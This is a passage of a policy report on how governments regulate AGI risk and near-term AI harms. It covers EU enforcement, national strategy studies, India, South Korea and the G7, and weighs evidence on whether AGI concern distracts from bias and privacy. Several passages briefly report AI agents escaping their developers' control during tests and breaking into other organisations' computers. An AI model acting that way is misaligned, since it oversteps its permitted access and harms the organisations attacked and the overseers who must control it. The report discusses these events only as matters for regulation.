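The Commission has few technical staff to check the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the enforcement powers began. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to improve the EU's ability to verify what companies report, since the most demanding duties depend largely on developers' own statements.

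The most prominent case on near-term harms so far falls under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images that people had made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission used this law because the AI Act's ban on such systems did not yet exist.

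Politics may also slow enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890m fine on Google under a separate digital competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Soares quotes him warning that it would pay a very big price. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

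By early December, four months in, the Commission had not announced a fine on any developer of general-purpose models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

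Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. But the duty to assess systemic risk covers dangers that come from developing a model, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, European law will apply to work inside AI companies' laboratories. If the exemption applies instead, the EU could act only after release, and the duties meant for an AI system that escapes its developer's control would not apply if it escaped before then.

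## Other countries: how often national strategies address AGI at all

Most countries have neither a company that builds frontier models nor a law like the EU's. Researchers have found very little about AGI in these countries' official documents. Their counts are less reliable than they look, because they depend on which documents the researchers read and what they looked for. The same studies suggest that governments that don't mention AGI focus mostly on economic growth, and give near-term harms less attention than critics of AGI policy might hope.

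### Twelve governments and ten keywords

Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, examined documents from the EU and 11 countries: Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They concluded that none of these governments' official AI documents addressed AGI. They suggested that lawmakers might think existing laws are adequate or see no need for special laws until somebody builds AGI.

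Koundouri's team compared each government's approach to matters such as risk and auditing, and counted how often ten keywords appeared: "risk", "trustworthiness", "privacy", "reliability", "intellectual property", "safe", "secure", "liability", "ethic" and "explainable". The list did not include "AGI" or "alignment", so the main finding, that the term AGI appears in none of the texts, comes from a separate observation.

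The choice of texts is a bigger problem. An appendix lists them, and for three governments it leaves out the documents most likely to mention the subject:

| Government | Documents examined | Relevant documents left out |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025); Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | National AI Strategy (2021), which promises to take the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously |
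| United States | Two 2025 memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI | 2023 research plan, which names existential risk from AGI |
| China | Rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and weather services | 2021 ethical norms; 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework |

The British bill was a private member's bill, which the government had not written. The American memos are instructions for officials on using or buying software, so a discussion of AGI there would have been surprising. The study shows that AGI was missing from the documents it examined, but these governments may have addressed it elsewhere.

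A search for the term "AGI" also misses governments that address the same risk under another name. Koundouri and colleagues did read the EU's AI Act, which covers loss of control but has no category for AGI. They acknowledge that researchers have no consistent working definition of AGI, which makes it hard to judge whether a policy addresses it.

The keyword counts are a poor guide to what governments care about. China's percentages are all multiples of about 0.046, which fits a text of roughly 2,200 words in which "risk" appeared once and "safe" three times. A second mention of "risk" would have doubled China's score for that word. Some of the sources are also unofficial, such as the newspaper and the law firm's blog that the appendix cites for Japan's AI bill.

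Koundouri and colleagues also hope that law will keep up, based on trends in academic publishing. They found 1,639 papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI in a scholarly database, and calculated that the number on AI law was growing faster. But they fitted their curves to only ten annual totals, and the curve for AI law has six adjustable coefficients, so it would closely follow almost any ten points. Faster growth in legal scholarship also may not mean that parliaments are passing laws any faster.

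### Why forty governments scored zero

Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who warned the UN Security Council about extinction, led a broader study, *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It scored 40 countries in six areas, including safety institutes, laws, research, international cooperation and planning to prevent existential risk from AI. The United States came first with 76 points out of 100, just ahead of the United Kingdom and China, and Peru came last with 15.8. The researchers marked government engagement in existential risk planning as "absent" in all 40 countries.

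Government planning makes up 60 per cent of the score in this area, and companies make up the other 40 per cent. Zeng and colleagues based the company part on the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for companies' existential safety strategies. Those grades covered four American companies, one Chinese company and Google DeepMind, which the index counts as British. The highest grade was a D+. A country whose companies earned 25 points out of 100 would have scored 10 for the whole area, with no points from government planning. The other 37 countries had no graded company and scored zero on both parts.

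The company grades have changed little since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies failing grades. Seven of the nine received higher grades for current harms than for existential safety, and the highest grade for current harms was Anthropic's B-.

A score of zero seems harsh for some governments. By February 2025, Britain had made its written promise about AGI, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and a Chinese standards committee had warned in a framework that AI might try to take control from humans. Zeng and colleagues gave credit for the Declaration under international cooperation and listed the Chinese framework among policy instruments. They could fairly reply that these texts are not plans, since none explains what officials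 would do if a model escaped its developer's control.

But Britain also had a staffed and funded institute whose remit included loss of control over AI, and it scored zero, as did Peru, which had no such institute. Zeng and colleagues do not say what a government must do to earn points. A scale that distinguished between a written statement, a responsible public body and a funded programme would have been more useful to ministers who wanted to improve their score.

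Zeng later led a different assessment with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). It examines 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. The indicators cover practical abilities that a government would need in an emergency, but none is named for existential-risk planning, so the results cannot show whether the earlier zeros would still stand. Sixteen of the 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth had them for limiting what a deployed system may do.

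This is a more useful test for a government that takes the possibility of AGI seriously but cannot say when it will arrive. A country can build an incident-reporting system without first deciding whether extinction is likely. The World Internet Conference report identifies misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It says that people still understand too little about what could trigger an existential catastrophe, and recommends assessing that risk in advance.

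### What 74 strategies promise

The largest of the three studies, Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), gives the best picture of what governments want from AI. Faveri and Bhasin looked for strategies from 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had published one. They excluded strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English, and added updated versions, which left 74 documents. They read each one and recorded whether it contained particular goals, methods and principles.

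| What the strategy includes | Number out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI, as a goal | 59 |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 |
| National security, as a goal | 15 |

No category in the study covers AGI, alignment or loss of control. The nearest are general ones such as "Ensure Safety and Security" and "Safe and Responsible AI", which would also apply to a strategy concerned only with faulty medical software. The sentence on AGI in Britain's 2021 strategy would therefore have fallen under a general category, and the results would not show that it was about AGI. Faveri and Bhasin based their categories on themes they noticed while reading, so the lack of an AGI category suggests that AGI did not come up often, though a search for it would have given stronger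 evidence.

Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, before most governments had reacted to ChatGPT. Their omission of AGI may reflect what officials knew at the time. Some of those governments have since joined international work on advanced AI without rewriting their strategies.

Fewer than a third of the strategies make human rights a goal, and fewer than half include human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles, so their omission of AGI does not prove that governments put near-term harms first. Faveri and Bhasin worry about "ethics washing", in which a government promises ethical AI but does little to bring it about.

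The figure of 23 understates the attention to near-term harms because the researchers counted privacy separately, as part of ethical use. A strategy could promise to protect personal data without making human rights a goal. Governments also deal with these harms outside their strategies. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts 376 government frameworks across 135 countries, on subjects that include children's rights, discrimination and cybersecurity. But a mention in a strategy or the existence of a framework does not show that people treated unfairly by an AI system can get the decision changed.

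*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African governments see AI mainly as an opportunity for development and treat risk as secondary. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. When these governments discuss safety, they concentrate on near-term risks, and fear of AGI has not displaced other concerns. These priorities are understandable for a country short of doctors and teachers.

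### Governing models that other countries build

A government with no frontier developer at home also has less power over AGI. For example, it can control which AI systems its hospitals buy but cannot inspect a laboratory in California. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that such countries should focus on how people use AI, because their attempts to constrain frontier developers had little effect even before American opposition grew stronger.

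*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* shows that most of the jurisdictions it covers, 19 countries and the EU, already address AGI. Loss of control is one of two risks that always bring a provision within the paper's scope. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it records are in binding law. Prohibitions on particular uses of a system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do, so officials usually have to wait until someone misuses a system before they can act. Outside the EU, none of the governments legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop.

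These countries can still contribute research and testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, publishes guidance on evaluating AI systems, though this is closer to testing than to alignment research. Singapore's institute hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which includes specifying a system's purpose and verifying that the finished system serves it. Canada set up a safety institute in November 2024, and a Canadian public body helps fund Britain's Alignment Project. Australia also supports that project, although in late 2025 its government dropped a plan for mandatory AI guardrails.

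### India: innovation before restraint

In November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which a committee of experts had drafted. The committee listed loss of control as a risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination, poor transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It recommended human oversight at critical points, and automatic limits for systems that act too fast for a person to intervene, such as trading software. It did not propose separate rules for AGI, and the guidelines do not require developers to test for loss of control.

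The committee gave two main reasons for this light approach. It thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and it wanted responsible innovation to take priority over cautionary restraint, all else being equal. It also asked for an Indian method of assessing risk that would draw on evidence of actual harm. Such a method suits discrimination, because officials can compare how a system has treated different groups, but it is much less suitable for loss of control over an AGI, because evidence of harm may come too late.

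Fairness is one of the guidelines' seven principles, but people harmed by a biased system still have to rely on general law. India's data protection act dates from 2023, but most of its duties do not apply until May 2027, and the government can exempt its own agencies. This gap is serious because Indian states already use software to decide who receives benefits. Al Jazeera reported in 2024, after an investigation, that a system combining government databases in Telangana had wrongly excluded poor families from subsidised food.

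India's government has funded some work on these problems, including projects to reduce bias and protect privacy. But its original budget for the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, allotted only about 0.2bn of roughly 103.7bn rupees, or 0.2 per cent, to safe and trusted AI. Most of the rest was for computing power, start-ups, training and applications. Work on both AGI risk and near-term harms has therefore had to compete with industrial policy for funding.

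In February 2026 India hosted the fourth of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Britain had called its meeting a "safety" summit, France chose "action" and India chose "impact". India organised the discussions around people, the planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Poorer countries had reason to welcome this broader agenda, since the earlier summits had spent little time on who could afford computing power or whether AI worked in their languages.

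More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. Leading AI companies also promised to share anonymised data on how people use their products and to test models in more languages. Better testing in Hindi or Tamil could reveal both biased answers and safeguards that work only in English. Sam Altman told the summit that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but the governments did not agree on any limits for frontier models.

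### South Korea: one act for both kinds of risk

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it combines duties for the most powerful systems with duties for systems used in decisions that affect people's lives. Its stated purposes are to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and make the country more competitive. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry.

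Article 32 requires an operator whose system passes a threshold of training computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in President Biden's revoked order, and added conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. When the law took effect, officials thought that no existing model met all the conditions.

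The Korean Act does not mention AGI as a category or specify which dangerous abilities a company must look for. This may be why the mapping of middle powers, which counts assessing risks and testing a model as separate obligations, finds no binding evaluation duty outside the EU. A Korean developer could perhaps satisfy Article 32 with a careful written analysis, while a company following the EU's Code of Practice would have to test whether its model could evade supervision.

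The Act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis. The institute's mandate includes loss of control, while its American counterpart focuses on weapons and cybersecurity, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). That paper finds the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios weak but supports research on them, partly because better measurement would make governments less likely to overreact.

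To address near-term harms, the Act creates a category of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring, lending and decisions about public services. Operators must manage the risks, provide for human oversight, and be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible. They must also try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but the Act does not require them to complete an assessment.

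In early 2021 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, after it made hateful remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on private messages from users of another of its apps, and the privacy regulator fined the company about 103m won. The case involved both bias and privacy, and the regulator could act under a data protection law that had no provisions specific to chatbots.

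It is uncertain whether the new Act would help the families waiting for housing benefit. Decisions about eligibility for public services are on the high-impact list, but under the ministry's guidance it also matters whether a person makes the final decision, and in that example inspectors do. Korean civil society groups also object that many of the duties protect "users", meaning the bank or public body that operates the system, rather than the people it is used to assess. In the benefits case, the user would be the housing ministry.

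Penalties are low for both kinds of risk. The maximum fine is 30m won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A company that neglected Article 32 would normally be fined only if it then ignored an order to correct the problem. The fine is trivial for a developer that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. South Korea has put AGI-related risk into binding law earlier than most countries, but the law relies on companies being willing to comply.

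### The G7's retreat from safety, and what changed in 2026

South Korea and India were writing their AI rules while richer democracies were losing interest in AI safety. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces this change through the G7's statements. French President François Mitterrand first raised AI in a 1982 speech, but the topic almost disappeared from the group's documents until 2016. For the next few years, the G7 wrote mostly about AI's economic benefits, with some attention to bias, privacy and security.

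After ChatGPT appeared, Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process. This produced a voluntary code of conduct that asks companies building advanced AI to invest in safety research and to evaluate the risk of models copying themselves, one of the behaviours that people worried about AGI fear most. In 2024, the G7's statements still discussed AI's opportunities alongside its risks.

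At the 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that never used the word "safety". The only risks they mentioned were pressure on electricity grids and some people missing out on the technology. They did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological weapons. Kraus gives several reasons for the change, including the Trump administration's hostility to regulation, competition with China, lobbying and the growing profits from AI. He adds that France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, before Trump's re-election, when it had its own promising developer, Mistral.

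Kraus finds the same shift at the Paris summit, the Munich Security Conference and NATO, which is stronger evidence than one missing word in one statement. His method can't separate AGI risk from near-term harms, since governments have used "safety" for both. The distinction hardly matters here because the 2025 statement neglected both.

Governments have moved in both directions since Kraus wrote in August 2025. By February 2026 the international network of AI safety institutes had dropped "safety" from its name and become a network for measurement, evaluation and science, though its members still compare testing methods. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The chair of the accompanying conference called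 for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management.

The strongest statements about losing control of AI came later in the year from national leaders and from talks between the United States and China, after companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Burnham chose the G20 for his proposed compact. Discussion of AI risk had revived by late 2026, but much of it had moved to forums that include China and India, which are not G7 members.

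## Whether concern about AGI takes attention and money from bias and privacy

Critics often call AGI policy a distraction from the harms that AI already causes. This is a claim about cause and effect. Governments may neglect bias and privacy for many reasons, and concern about AGI is to blame only if the victims of unfair or intrusive systems would have had more help without it. The claim has three parts, and some could be true while others are false:

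- *Public attention*: warnings about AGI make people less concerned about near-term harms.
- *Public money*: governments spend on AGI risk what they would otherwise have spent on dealing with bias and privacy.
- *Legislative effort*: bills on bias and privacy fail, or pass late, because lawmakers are busy with AGI.

Researchers seem to have tested only the first part by experiment.

### The two public statements of 2023 and their critics

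The dispute became prominent in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. The letter, which more than 31,000 people signed, asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also warned of propaganda and job losses and called for independent audits and liability for harm, but it did not mention discrimination or privacy.

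The first work the letter cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others about the biases and other harms of large language models. They did not welcome the citation, and replied on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They wanted attention on companies that exploited workers, took other people's data and gathered power in a few hands. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such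 as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, made the point more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The second statement came on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Bengio, Russell, Altman, Amodei and many others had signed a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The center added that people must also address the harms AI was already causing, but the signed sentence did not mention them.

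In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issues. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already urged people to notice when science fiction was being presented as science. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later agreed that fears of apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. The article also objects that people in rich countries decide which future disaster deserves the world's attention, while misinformation campaigns have already done damage in poorer countries such as Kenya.

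These critics disagree about whether AGI is possible, but they all assume that the amount of attention is fixed. That assumption is more plausible for a newspaper's front page than for a whole society, where a frightening story about one danger of a technology may make people more suspicious of the technology in general.

### Who gains from talk of AGI?

*Nature*'s editors also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A company that warns that its product could escape human control is also advertising the product's power, which may attract investors. Officials may decide that only the company's engineers can keep the public safe. And if people blame a runaway machine, fewer may ask what its maker did with their data. For this reason, *Stochastic Parrots* insists that responsibility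 lies with the people who build a system.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the argument further by tracing the ambition to build AGI to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres connect these movements with twentieth-century eugenics. In their summary, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they say that people building AGI harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They also argue on engineering grounds, as Jaiswal (2025) describes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can build a system safely if its uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a machine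 meant to do everything has no such specification.

Critics have objected to the historical argument. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that many of the repugnant thought experiments Torres cites are ordinary in academic moral philosophy. The engineering argument seems stronger, but it is a reason to worry about AGI and supports some of the caution urged in the pause letter. An idea's origins are also weak evidence of whether a capable system would resist being switched off.

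*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the charge that companies' talk of extinction diverts effort from present harms into steps that need evidence. The talk would have to increase hype and investment, and the extra investment would have to draw effort away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract people from present harms. But it finds that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands, and that OpenAI's restrictive agreements discouraged discussion of every kind of harm.

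Altman's record gives the critics some support. He signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and the next year OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophes. The White House Accord of September 2026 also resembles what the critics feared, since the companies promised to police their own models' alignment but made no commitments on discrimination or privacy.

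But the theory does not explain everyone's behaviour. Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, left Google so he could speak about the dangers. Meta has been among the companies most hostile to AI regulation, but its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. If fear of AGI were a reliable way to escape regulation, Meta would have had good reason to encourage it.

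### What it takes to dismiss a severe risk

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, replied to *Nature*. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals treat many people with chest pains who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake.

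Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks the tolerable risk for something that might kill everybody should be at least as low as for a commercial flight, which he estimates at one serious accident in ten million flights. By that standard, anyone who wants to set AGI risk aside has to argue that it is extremely unlikely. *Nature*'s editors had questioned the motives of people warning about AGI, and Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to show that those people were wrong.

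Price considers the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a bad enough outcome. He answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities as personal judgements, but Price can reply that being unable to calculate a probability doesn't make it close to zero.

His rule is a good answer to the view that AGI deserves no attention at all. It doesn't show how much attention AGI deserves, and it partly assumes that the distraction claim is wrong. The hospital can accept false alarms because a healthy patient loses only an afternoon. If preparing for AGI took money from the people who correct unfair benefits systems, a false alarm about AGI would also harm families, who would wait longer for their rent money. Price recognises that time and money are limited. He thinks people should care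 about both kinds of risk and that a coordinated approach would waste less, but he offers no figures on what governments have given up.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, provide the best evidence on public attention. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, that May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by sex and political ideology.

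Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to produce the texts, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

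Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how many points existential-risk headlines moved the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of tests.

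| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
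| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The only result that suggests distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Based on that study's figures, the true change in perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, but a slight one is still possible.

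In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because the existential harms include human extinction. Some people may not have taken the extinction scenarios seriously enough to compare them with the immediate harms.

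These results measure opinions immediately after people read five short texts. Months of news coverage might have a different effect, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of stories about the end of the world. Participants also did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They could rate both nine out of ten, whereas money a minister spends on one is not available for the other. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the experiments support about that much. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating them as proof that the distraction claim is false.

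*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether concern about AGI affects institutions' agendas, funding and hiring. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. This could happen without any change in public opinion. For example, if a prime minister invites 100 people to a summit and most of them study frontier models, discrimination may get less time.

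### What polls ask, and what they leave out

Nobody appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments since they came out in April 2025, and they would be worth repeating now that AI agents have broken into real companies. Ordinary polls are a poor substitute, but they also show that the public has not lost interest in near-term harms. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported for Fox News that in April 2026, 63 per cent of American voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13 per cent thought it helped. For jobs, the figures were 56 and 21 per cent. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier but about the same as in 2023.

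People kept worrying about privacy and jobs through three years of warnings about extinction, so the warnings did not end those concerns. People might still have worried more without the warnings, but a poll cannot show whether they would have.

Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, but *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of older surveys, cites one in which only 12 per cent feared catastrophic results from very advanced AI. The review finds that people worry mainly about jobs and privacy, which are near-term concerns, and about loss of control, which is one of the AGI camp's main concerns.

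Asking people to choose among risks is more informative than asking about each separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, about 12.5 per cent would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1) and dangerous capabilities (21.6). The experts were too divided for any single risk to have crowded out the rest, and second place went to the concentration of power, which Gebru and her co-authors complained was ignored.

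People who want the public to act on AI risk may have a reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If campaigners followed this advice, worry about AGI would bring more publicity to nearer harms, though probably to those that poll well, which might not include unfair treatment of a small minority.

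### Comparing what governments spend

No government publishes its spending on AGI risk and on AI bias in the same form. The closest comparison is between the institutes that test advanced models and the regulators that enforce privacy and discrimination laws. The American figures are for fiscal 2024. The figures for the British regulators are for about the same time, and the figure for the British institute is its initial annual budget.

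| Body | Main work | Budget for a year |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Testing advanced models | up to $10m |
| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Discrimination at work | $455m |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection, including privacy, and competition | about $426m |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Testing advanced models | £50m |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection | about £70m |
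| UK Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination and human rights | about £17m |

The two American regulators had about 88 times as much money as the American institute. The two British regulators together had less than twice as much as the British institute, and Britain's equality commission had about a third as much as that institute. People can therefore support the distraction claim by quoting the British figures or oppose it by quoting the American ones.

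Neither set of figures settles whether concern about AGI takes money from work on bias and privacy. Most of what these regulators do has nothing to do with AI. If the employment commission spent 1 per cent of its budget on tackling biased software, that would be $4.6m, less than half of what the AI institute could receive. The institutes do not spend everything on AGI risk, since they also test whether models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The information commissioner gets most of its money from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data, so that money would not have gone to AI testing in any case.

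Changes over time are a better test, because the claim is that one kind of spending reduced the other. Successive governments cut the budget of Britain's equality commission from about £70m a year when it began in 2007 to less than £20m by the late 2010s. Britain had no AI institute until 2023, so concern about AGI cannot have caused the cut. In the United States, Congress gave the employment commission $455m in both 2023 and 2024, even as Congress began funding the country's new AI institute.

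Research grants offer one case that looks more like displacement, although the programme that ended was always meant to be temporary. In 2019 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, began a $20m programme on fairness in AI that was planned to last three years. Amazon paid half, and the last call for proposals was in 2021. In 2023 the foundation opened another $20m programme, on the safety of systems that learn, with part of the money from the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. In May that year it also helped fund a new $20m institute on trustworthy AI, which studies how to involve the communities that AI affects. In 2025 the foundation cancelled many grants connected with diversity and misinformation because the Trump administration objected to those subjects.

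There is also no sign that concern about AGI has taken charitable money from work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1m over three years, or about $330,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave DAIR $1.1m over two years, or $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200m for work mainly on AI's present effects. Fear of AGI may have helped organisations that work on present harms, by making foundations more interested in AI of any kind.

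The critics' best example is the British institute's 2025 decision to stop working on bias while continuing its work on loss of control, though the government gave security rather than AGI as its reason.

### Why bills on bias and privacy failed

In July 2022 a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have created a national privacy law, barred companies from using personal data in discriminatory ways, and required large companies to assess their algorithms. The full House never voted on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would override California's stronger law, and Senator Maria Cantwell thought its enforcement was too weak. At the time of the committee vote, ChatGPT had not been released and few people in Congress were discussing AGI.

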